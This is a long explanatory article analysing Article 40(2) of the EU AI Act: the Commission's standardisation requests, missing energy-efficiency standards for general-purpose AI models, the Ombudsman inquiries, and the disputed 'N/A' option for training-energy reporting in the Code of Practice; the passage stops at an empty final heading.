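# EU AI Act Article 40(2): standards for general-purpose AI documentation and energy efficiency

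## What does Article 40(2) require, and of whom?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Like much EU product law, it states duties in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to standards written by committees of experts. Article 40(2) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask Europe's standards bodies to write certain documents, some of them about the energy that AI consumes. The standards bodies may refuse. The article imposes no duties on AI companies. It does not require them to save electricity, and they do not have to follow the resulting standards.

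Article 40(2) covers both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A high-risk AI system is one with a use, such as remote biometric identification, that the Act subjects to its strictest requirements short of a ban. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many different systems. The "provider" of either is the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market.

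### How a European standard gains legal effect

The procedure for requesting standards predates the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU's general standardisation law, the Commission may ask a recognised standards body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) for a European standard or a "European standardisation deliverable", a lesser document such as a technical specification or report. The Commission consults the standards bodies and EU-funded stakeholder groups, then adopts a formal decision, called a standardisation request, that sets the document's required content and deadline. The receiving body has one month to accept or refuse the request.

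The standards bodies draft the standards. CEN and CENELEC do their AI work in a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. European Commission officials attend as observers without a vote and explain what the law means. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into this process. The Commission replied that it monitors the procedure and checks that the content matches the law, but may not interfere with the technical substance.

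Once the committee has finished a standard, the Commission assesses it, using for the AI Act a checklist that it shares with the standards bodies. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A document on how a company should develop a model could have difficulty meeting that last criterion.

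If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A European standard that a standards body has written at the Commission's request, to support EU law of this kind, is called a "harmonised standard", and citation in the Journal gives it legal force. Authorities then presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Following the standard before citation gives no such presumption, as the Commission told the Ombudsman. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

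Even a cited standard is voluntary. The legal definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, describes a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Following one makes it easier for a provider to prove that it has obeyed the law. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models who follow neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code of practice must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

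### What the Commission must ask for

The current wording of the provision, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, contains several instructions of different strength.

The Commission must issue standardisation requests for high-risk systems "without undue delay", covering all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These requirements deal with matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy.

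The instruction is softer for general-purpose models, where the Commission is to issue requests on the obligations in Chapter V, Sections 2 and 3, "as applicable". Section 2 sets out the general duties of providers of these models: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Section 3 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale damage.

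The Act does not define "as applicable". In Article 40(1), the same words only match systems to the requirements for systems and models to the obligations for models. If they have the same function in Article 40(2), the Commission must issue a request on models just as it must on high-risk systems. But the drafters wrote "all" before the high-risk requirements and left it out before the model obligations, which suggests that the Commission may decide whether and when to issue a request on models. Its conduct so far fits this looser interpretation, since both of its requests, from 2023 and 2025, concern high-risk systems. However, Article 53 allows model providers to rely on codes of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", so the legislators evidently expected such a standard eventually, though they set no date.

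Under the next sentence, the standardisation request "shall also ask for deliverables" on the resource performance of AI systems and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Because this sentence uses "shall" without "as applicable", the Commission cannot treat the subject as optional. The only timing requirement is the general instruction to issue requests without undue delay.

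The rest of Article 40(2) is mostly procedural. The Commission must consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, and other stakeholders. It must specify that the standards have to be clear and consistent with those for other regulated products, and it must ask the standards bodies for evidence of their best efforts.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added another instruction through an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission must now also request documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product legislation at the same time. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system might have to test and document it twice. The addition does not concern energy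 or general-purpose models.

Its wording covers "standardisation deliverables, including, as appropriate, harmonised standards", and includes the presumption of conformity as an aim. The energy sentence uses only the word "deliverables" and doesn't mention a presumption. A harmonised standard on energy is therefore possible, but a technical report would meet the literal requirement.

Article 40 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements because the standards were late, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, but did not change Article 40's starting date.

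### Two readings of the energy sentence

For AI systems, the sentence calls for deliverables on "reporting and documentation processes" that improve resource performance, such as by reducing a high-risk system's consumption of energy and other resources over its lifecycle. For general-purpose models, it calls for deliverables "on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose AI models". Readers can disagree about whether "reporting and documentation processes" also applies to this last part.

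If the phrase "reporting and documentation processes" in Article 40(2) also covers the energy-efficient development of general-purpose AI models, the standards bodies would write documents about reporting, such as a common method for recording how much energy was used to train a model. If it does not, they would write about efficient development itself and tell developers how to produce a model with less energy.

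The grammar favours efficient development. The word "on" appears twice, and each time it seems to introduce a subject of its own. Article 112, which orders a later review of this work, points the same way: in the text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the review concerns deliverables "on the energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models, with no reference to reporting. Germany's network regulator has paraphrased the provision in much the same spirit. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* page, a request under Article 40(2) addresses lower consumption by high-risk systems and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. (This is a gloss on the law. It is not evidence that the Commission has issued such a request.)

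The rest of the Act supports the reporting interpretation. The only energy duty it places on model providers is to document, so a deliverable about reporting would help them comply, while one about efficient training would not help them meet any obligation. That is a reason to think a reporting deliverable would be more useful, but the wording of Article 40(2) still leans towards efficient development. In practice, the two interpretations differ less than they seem to, because nobody can show that a training method saves energy without an agreed way of measuring energy use.

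On either interpretation, the wording covers energy and other resources used over a high-risk system's whole lifecycle, but only the energy used to develop a general-purpose model. The electricity a model uses to answer users falls outside the literal terms unless the model is part of a high-risk system.

### Why an energy standard may carry no presumption of conformity

Article 40(1) grants a presumption of conformity only to the extent that a standard covers the Act's requirements or obligations, and Article 53 repeats this condition for general-purpose models. An energy standard can therefore give a model provider this presumption only to the extent that it covers what the Act obliges the provider to do about energy.

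Article 53 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these providers) or national authorities. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the documentation must contain, including the computational resources used in training (such as the number of floating point operations, which are single arithmetic steps), the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used.

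None of this sets a required level of efficiency. If two providers train equally capable models and one uses ten times as much electricity as the other, both comply as long as they document their consumption properly. A standard on efficient training would therefore cover no obligation in the Act, and a provider that followed it would gain no presumption of conformity. The Act sets no efficiency level for high-risk systems either. The European Parliament and Council describe the requirements for those systems as a response to bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, a list that does not include energy use.

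A standard on documentation could set out how to measure or estimate the energy a model consumes and how to record the result, which would cover an item in Annex XI. If it were a harmonised standard and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, a provider that followed it would benefit from the presumption of conformity for that part of its documentation. The most direct way to get such a standard is a request covering the obligations in Chapter V, but the words "as applicable" give the Commission discretion over such requests. The sentence on energy is mandatory, but it may lead only to documents without legal effect.

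The Commission can set a measurement method without waiting for the standards bodies. Article 53 lets it adopt delegated acts, secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block, setting out how providers measure and calculate the figures on computation and energy in Annex XI. Such an act would bind providers, which a standard cannot do, but it too would regulate only the reported figures, not how much energy providers use.

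The Act's other fallback is the common specification, a set of technical rules that the Commission writes itself when standardisation fails. The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard for the relevant requirements or obligations. That request must have failed, either because every standards body refused it or because the standard missed its deadline, did not comply with the request, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Finally, no cited standard may exist on the subject or be expected within a reasonable period. Providers that follow a common specification get the same presumption of conformity as with a standard. Those that do not must justify their own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same points, it must repeal the specification.

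Common specifications are a weak fallback for energy. The Commission cannot adopt them unless it has first requested a standard on the general-purpose obligations. Even then, they could cover only what the Act already requires, which is documentation of energy use. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it had no plans "at this stage" for common specifications, even for the high-risk standards that were running late.

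### From a duty on providers to a duty on the Commission

Parliament had wanted a stronger requirement. The National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) reported that it adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. That position set duties for providers of "foundation models", the term then used for large models that others adapt to many tasks. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* says these providers would have had a legal duty to use applicable standards to reduce energy and resource use and to increase efficiency. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI Foundation Models and Generative Purpose AI* adds that the duty would have begun once the relevant standards were published, and that those standards would also have had to allow consumption to be measured and recorded.

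The negotiators kept the idea of energy standards, but the final Act does not require providers to use them. An intermediate draft, preserved on Algolia's *Article 40* page, still has bracketed placeholders for the chapter on general-purpose models, but its energy sentence is almost word for word the one now in force. Providers must now prepare the documentation described in Annex XI, and the Commission is responsible for the rest.

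By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the progress of the deliverables on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. It must also assess whether further measures are necessary, "including binding measures or actions", send the report to Parliament and the Council, and make it public. The 2026 amendments did not change this review, Article 41, Article 53 or Annex XI. The Commission must consider binding measures but need not propose any. It cannot set a binding efficiency level itself, because its delegated powers over general-purpose models cover only the documentation and the criteria for classifying a model as one with systemic risk. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to amend the Act.

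## Has the Commission requested these standards, and what has been written?

The Commission has sent CEN and CENELEC two standardisation requests on AI, the first in May 2023 and its replacement in June 2025. Both concern high-risk systems, and neither covers energy, resource performance or general-purpose models. Germany's network regulator describes a request that covers energy, but the Commission's own account of its requests does not support this. JTC 21 has published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, but it contains no requirements.

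### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission adopted the first request, C(2023)3215 (also numbered M/593), on 22 May 2023. Unsurprisingly, it did not include energy standards. The AI Act was still a proposal, and Parliament did not adopt its position, which included the duty on providers to use energy standards, until three weeks later.

The replacement, M/613 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025), came almost eleven months after the Act entered into force, so timing does not explain its contents. The Commission said it replaced the old request mainly because the content had to match the final Act and because CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. It updated the legal references and dates but kept the scope. The ten subjects are risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record-keeping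 through logs, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after a system is on the market) and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission adds instructions on each subject in an annex. It explains, for example, that "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform its task, which is broader than statistical accuracy. It gives no instructions on energy and mentions the environment only in general statements of purpose, such as a list of public interests that also includes health, democracy and the rule of law. JTC 21 could hardly derive a method for measuring electricity use from that, and in the same annex the Commission tells it to concentrate on the specific risks of high-risk systems.

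The omission of the energy sentence does not look like an oversight, because the Commission uses the sentences of Article 40(2) on either side of it elsewhere in the request. It asks CEN and CENELEC for evidence of their best efforts, and it repeats that the standards must be clear and consistent with those for other products.

The Commission may not have broken the law. Article 40 did not apply until 2 August 2026, so in June 2025 the Commission could say that it had no duty yet to ask for energy deliverables. That defence lapsed once the article applied. The Act also refers to "requests" in the plural, which leaves room to deal with energy separately, but this defence gets weaker with time because the Act requires the requests "without undue delay".

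The Commission did not request a separate standard on technical documentation, even for high-risk systems. It told CEN and CENELEC to cover that requirement in their other standards, particularly the one on quality management. Providers of general-purpose models therefore have no separate documentation standard for high-risk systems that they could adapt.

The deadline for all ten subjects was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request, and CEN and CENELEC missed it. They had two months to submit an updated work programme and had to report on progress every three months, so the first regular report would have been due after the standards themselves.

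The request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission can widen it sooner, since the request invites CEN and CENELEC to report if they think a change of scope is appropriate. The July 2026 amendment also obliges the Commission to request documents on complying with the AI Act and product legislation together, which the 2025 request does not list as a subject. If the Commission writes a new request for these documents, it could add energy efficiency as a subject.

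### A plan from March 2025

Three months before the June request, the European Commission had announced a much broader plan for AI standards in *The 2025 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2025), its yearly list of the standards it intends to request. Action 11, one of 78 in the programme, covers the requirements for high-risk systems, the obligations of general-purpose model providers, and "reporting and documentation processes" to improve the resource efficiency of AI systems and ensure the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.

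These are the subjects of Article 40(2) as it then stood, but without the words "as applicable", which make the instruction on general-purpose models uncertain. In March 2025, the Commission was therefore planning to request standards on general-purpose models as well.

Action 11 also suggests how the Commission reads the Act's ambiguous sentence on energy. The Commission paraphrases it to mean that reporting and documentation processes should both improve the efficiency of systems and ensure that developers build general-purpose models with less energy. This is the reporting interpretation, which is the less natural reading of the Act's grammar. A work programme cannot change the meaning of a regulation, but the Commission will write any future request. If it still reads the sentence this way, it will probably ask for a common method of recording energy use before it asks for advice on training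 models efficiently.

The European Commission's June request left out most of Action 11 and did not refer to it. It cited Action 15 of the previous year's programme, which had announced a revision of the 2023 request. The most likely explanation is that officials treated the June decision as an overdue update to the 2023 request and left the new subjects for later. This is an inference from a single citation, and a lack of enthusiasm for energy standards would have produced the same result.

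The 2026 programme gives AI more prominence than the 2025 programme, which did not include it among its six priorities. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission’s Annual Union Work Programme 2026* (2026), the new programme contains 43 actions under five priorities, the first of which is "Artificial Intelligence and the transition to a data economy". CEN and CENELEC's summary mentions neither general-purpose models nor the energy that AI consumes, and its green priority refers to the eco-design of products. These omissions are weak evidence about the programme itself, because a one-page summary has no room for the wording of individual actions. Even an explicit action on energy would only be a statement of intent, which can achieve little, as Action 11 shows.

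### Germany's regulator and the missing request

The Bundesnetzagentur, however, writes as if the Commission had already issued the energy request. It says that the resulting standards "have not yet been delivered", and that detailed requirements for documenting the energy efficiency of AI therefore do not exist yet. If this is right, the Commission has already made the energy request that Article 40(2) requires, and the standards bodies are late.

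In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described one request from 2023 and "an amended version in 2025", both for high-risk systems, and gave the reference number of each. It mentioned no third request. The Bundesnetzagentur gives no date or reference number for the request it describes.

The two accounts conflict, but not directly. The Ombudsman had asked about harmonised standards, so the Commission might not have thought to mention a request for lesser documents such as technical reports. It could also have issued a request after February. But the regulator's description follows the Act's wording so closely that the regulator has probably presented what the Commission must do as something the Commission has done. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* also reports that the Commission was still studying how to measure the energy,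 and it would be odd to order an energy standard at that stage. A separate request remains possible, but the only evidence for it is one unreferenced paragraph. Either way, providers do not have an energy standard to follow.

### What JTC 21 has written on the environment

JTC 21 can work on subjects the Commission has not requested. For example, its technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18145:2025 covers environmentally sustainable AI, which is not one of the ten subjects in either request.

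A technical report collects information, such as concepts and existing practice, but contains no requirements. An auditor therefore cannot certify that a model complies with TR 18145, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The report may still matter for Article 40(2), because a technical report is enough to satisfy the literal wording of its sentence on energy. If the Commission made a request, JTC 21 could respond with a revised TR 18145. That might not make energy reporting comparable across providers, though, because a document without requirements leaves each provider free to choose its own method.

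There is little sign of work beyond the report. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described the committee's main drafts as standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, all for high-risk systems. It mentioned no work on general-purpose models or energy. CEN-CENELEC noted in April 2026 that all its technical bodies must consider the environment when they draft or revise a standard, but this rule is not specific to AI.

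There is also little pressure from inside the committee for an energy standard. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. The Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) represents the environment and receives about €833,000 a year for all its standards work. The European Commission called it "less active" on AI and said it seemed to be monitoring the work without joining the technical discussions. The consumer organisation has experts in every JTC 21 working group. ECOS may well have decided that its staff were more useful elsewhere, since the committee had no mandate on energy. But if the Commission does request an energy standard, the companies whose consumption it would measure will start with more people on the committee than ECOS has.

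### How long the high-risk standards have taken

The high-risk standards give some idea of how long an energy standard could take. After CEN and CENELEC reported delays in September 2024, the Commission had about a dozen officials review every draft in February 2025. The officials found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on AI management systems, could cover the Act's quality management requirement. It decided that the standard was unsuitable, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. In the Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas in ISO management standards it generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. An energy standard might face fewer problems of definition, because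 the kilowatt-hour already has an agreed meaning.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the late AI standards. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft, and then a formal vote by the national members. They gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed the late standards to be published straight after a successful enquiry. Skipping the formal vote saves months, but it removes a stage at which national members could have rejected the final text.

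The Commission had not cited any standards for the AI Act when it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026. In October 2026, 41 months after the first request, it cited EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management. The other standards were not finished. JTC 21 held its fifteenth plenary meeting from 6 to 9 October, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described the work as on the "final stretch" in a newsletter item that CEN-CENELEC (2026) published on 28 October.

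If the Commission requested a harmonised standard on energy documentation in January 2027 and JTC 21 needed the same 41 months, citation would follow in mid-2030, nearly two years after the Commission's first report on energy-efficient development is due. This comparison is rough. The work could go faster because measuring electricity is a narrower task than managing the quality of every kind of high-risk system, and the committee has more experience than it had in 2023. A technical specification or report could also appear much sooner, because it does not need citation. But JTC 21 still has high-risk standards to finish, and companies need those before the requirements apply in December 2027.

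### The complaint about secrecy

Outsiders cannot easily find out what JTC 21 is planning, on energy or anything else. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, began asking the Commission about the committee in December 2024. In May 2025 it requested the affiliations of the committee's experts and the agendas and minutes of one working group. It complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, before the Commission answered that request. The Commission said that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

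Corporate Europe Observatory's legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting must be open as well. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests in a process it considered "dominated by a few large companies".

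The European Commission rejected most of this. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the judgments do not cover drafts or minutes, and that disclosing those would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also refused to extend the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and under the same rule employees of AI companies could not take part in JTC 21. This is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but not to the more modest demand that experts disclose whom they work for.

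On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire whose results suggest that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Because the figure combines these four groups, it does not show how many experts represent civil society, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission also argued that industry has to play a central part because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

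CEN and CENELEC pointed to the material they publish, including ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which has about 500 subscribers. It is a useful guide to the committee's work, but its editors warn that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it covers. CEN and CENELEC's internal rules still restrict working documents to participating organisations.

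Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, did not think the Commission had settled the matter. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the Court had not ruled on documents from the drafting stage. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

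Her decision, dated 25 November 2026, found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) led with the call for more transparency.

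The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions. A standardisation request is a formal Commission decision with a reference number, so the public can find out what the Commission has requested. But without access to agendas and minutes, the public cannot easily find out whether JTC 21 has discussed an energy standard, or who argued against one.

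## How do providers document energy use without a standard?

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document the energy those models consume, though no standard sets out how to do so. They can use the form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. A provider that signs the Code records how much energy it used to train a model, or enters "N/A" if a supplier has not given it the information it needs for an estimate. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the "N/A" option contradicts the AI Act and makes the duty unenforceable. The wording of Annex XI mostly supports his first claim, but the option does not make the duty unenforceable.

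### The Code in place of a standard

The Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Article 53(4) covers the duties that all providers of general-purpose models share, and Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026 is for high-risk systems, so providers of general-purpose models can still rely on the Code.

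The Act does not specify what would happen if the Commission cited a standard on energy documentation alone. Providers could presumably keep using the Code for everything else.

The Code protects a provider less than a cited standard would, because signatories get no presumption of conformity. The energy entries are in the Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, chair and vice-chair of the working group). One of its stated objectives is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, but it adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory had filled in the form correctly and still find that it had broken the law.

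Signing still has practical advantages. In a statement that Energy Daily reported in 2025, the Commission promised signatories "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Providers that have not signed the Code have the same duties under the Act and can fill in the same form. But a non-signatory that entered "N/A" for its training energy would have to justify the gap directly under Annex XI, because it would have no commitment under the Code to cite.

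### What signatories record

Signatories promise to document at least everything listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the EU market. They may use the form itself or their own format. They must keep the information up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model documents only the modification. The energy used for the original training is documented in the original provider's records.

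The form has four entries on energy. An authority could use the form's separate entries on computing resources to check an energy figure.

| Entry | What the provider records | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy | Measured or estimated megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" | AI Office and national authorities |
| Method for training energy | How the provider measured or estimated the figure, in about 100 words | AI Office and national authorities |
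| Computation for inference | Floating point operations on a benchmark task, to at least two significant figures | AI Office and national authorities |
| Method for inference | The task and the hardware | AI Office and national authorities |
| Computation for training | Number of operations | AI Office (at least two significant figures); national authorities (order of magnitude only) |
| Training time | Length of training | AI Office (calendar days, and days of use for each type of chip); national authorities (a range, such as one to three months) |

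Reporting energy use to two significant figures is a formatting rule and does little to show how accurate the estimate is. A provider whose estimate is wrong by a factor of two can still write it as 1.0 × 10² megawatt-hours, and the form has no entry for the margin of error. An authority can judge the number's reliability only from the description of the method, and 100 words leaves little room for detail.

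Providers do not have to report the energy used for inference, which means running the trained model. Oliver and Bommasani accept that the "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI includes inference, but they ask only about computation because the electricity used in inference depends on more than the model itself. For instance, the same model draws different amounts of power on different chips, and a provider that releases its model for others to run may never learn how much electricity they use.

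That is a sensible reason, but an authority with a completed form still does not know how much electricity the model uses to answer a request. Providers also choose the benchmark task themselves. The form suggests generating 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces) on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, but only as an example. If one provider tests its model on short answers and another on long documents, their figures will not be directly comparable.

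### Who can see the figures

The AI Office receives the energy figures only if it asks for them, and national authorities must request them through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the authority's task. Recipients must keep the information confidential.

Companies that build products on a model get other parts of the documentation without asking, but not the entries on energy or training computation. They may request further information, normally with an answer within 14 days, but the Code limits this to what they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. A request for energy data would be hard to justify on either ground, since the Act sets no energy limit for their systems. This fits poorly with Article 40(2), which calls for documents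 on reducing the energy that high-risk systems consume over their lifecycle. A company that builds such a system on a general-purpose model has no clear right under the Code to find out how much energy the model took to train or how much computation it needs to run.

The public has no right to the figures either. The Code only encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish some or all of their documentation.

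### The dispute over "N/A"

A signatory may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the amount because a compute or hardware provider, such as a cloud company, has not supplied critical information. It should then state in the entry on method what type of information it lacks. This option applies only to training energy, not to the entries on training time and computation.

Lagodinsky, who had followed the AI Act throughout the legislative process, objected to the exemption within weeks of the Code's publication. He called it a major loophole and urged the Commission to close it when assessing the Code's adequacy, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code at the start of August 2025 with the exemption unchanged. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body,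 also describes the exemption as a loophole that could undermine the disclosure rules.

Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency obligations unenforceable, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes what happened in between. The complainant, whom it does not name, had asked the Commission to amend the Code to match the Act. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. He had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity" across the EU.

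The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. This case is separate from her inquiry into the secrecy of standard-setting. She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting, explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code, and say how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act. She also asked for a first meeting by 20 March.

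The European Ombudswoman announced the end of the inquiry on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

### Is "N/A" compatible with Annex XI?

If a provider does not know its model's energy consumption, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from the computational resources used. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur tells providers the same. Annex XI gives no other option to providers that cannot make an estimate.

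The best textual argument for the Code is that Annex XI requires its information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". These words do not justify the exemption, because a cloud company's refusal to share data has nothing to do with the model's size or risk. They do give providers some flexibility, so a small company with a modest model might reasonably produce a rougher estimate than a large laboratory.

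There is also a practical argument that the law should not demand a number that a provider cannot produce. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, recalled that energy had come up during the negotiations on the Act but that "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024).

Measuring energy use precisely is hard, but a rough estimate needs much less information, most of which the form already requires. Signatories must record for the AI Office the total days of use for each type of chip. The form gives the example of 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 days on the newer H100. The data-centre versions of these chips have maximum power ratings of about 400 and 700 watts. Running at full power throughout, they would use about 3,800 and 3,400 megawatt-hours, or about 7,200 in total. This leaves out cooling and the rest of the servers, and chips do not always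 run at full power, so the true figure could be quite different. It is still an estimate based on computational resources, which is all that Annex XI requires.

A provider could struggle to estimate its energy use if it trained on a cloud company's own chips and the company did not disclose how much power they draw. Even then, it could work from the power use of comparable chips and explain the assumption. Cases where no estimate is possible must be rare, so hardly any signatory will qualify for "N/A" if the AI Office reads the condition strictly. The danger is that providers will treat "cannot be estimated" as "cannot be estimated accurately", and the form does little to discourage this.

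Based on the text, I therefore think Lagodinsky is right that the Code offers an exemption that the Act does not.

His claim that the exemption makes the obligation unenforceable is too strong. A voluntary code cannot amend a regulation, and signatories have accepted that following the Code does not settle whether they comply with the regulation. If a signatory enters "N/A", the AI Office can ask for its chip days, do the calculation itself and reject the entry. National authorities would find this harder, because they see only the order of magnitude of the computation and a range for the training time.

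The Commission's reply is weaker than the practical argument for "N/A". The Commission has a point that it cannot simply rewrite a code that industry, civil society and academics drew up and companies then signed. But Article 56 of the Act requires the assessment of a code to establish whether it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. That means checking each obligation, including the one to document energy consumption. The Commission could have endorsed the Code while stating that "N/A" does not satisfy Annex XI.

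The AI Office can also encourage a revision of the Code, and the Commission can set a measurement method in a delegated act. Under the form, providers describe their own methods only "in the absence of a delegated act".

Lagodinsky's proposal for an implementing act could have backfired. If the Commission had approved the Code unamended, the "N/A" option would have had formal backing across the EU.

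### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. Providers had already been required to document energy use for a year, but the Commission could not penalise those that did not. The Commission can now demand documentation, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which could include an unjustified "N/A".

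Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may have to reconstruct the energy use of training runs that finished years earlier from whatever records they and their suppliers kept.

The Commission's power to demand documents is its most useful power for checking energy use. The Commission has consulted on detailed rules for evaluating models, including how it would select and involve independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Experts with access to a model could run it to check the provider's figure for inference energy, but they would need the provider's records to check the electricity used in training, which can't be measured from the finished model.

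The AI Office could need those records years later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Signatories must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, so in most cases the Office could still check what a provider originally wrote about its energy use.

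## What would an energy standard have to define?

Two providers could train identical models on identical chips and honestly report very different amounts of energy, because the Code of Practice lets each choose its own method. A standard would have to define which computing counts as training, which equipment to include, and how to measure or estimate the power that equipment draws. If it also covered inference, it would need a unit of output, such as a prompt or a token. Several specifications already cover parts of this. The Commission has been studying the question but has not yet chosen a method.

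### Which computing counts as training?

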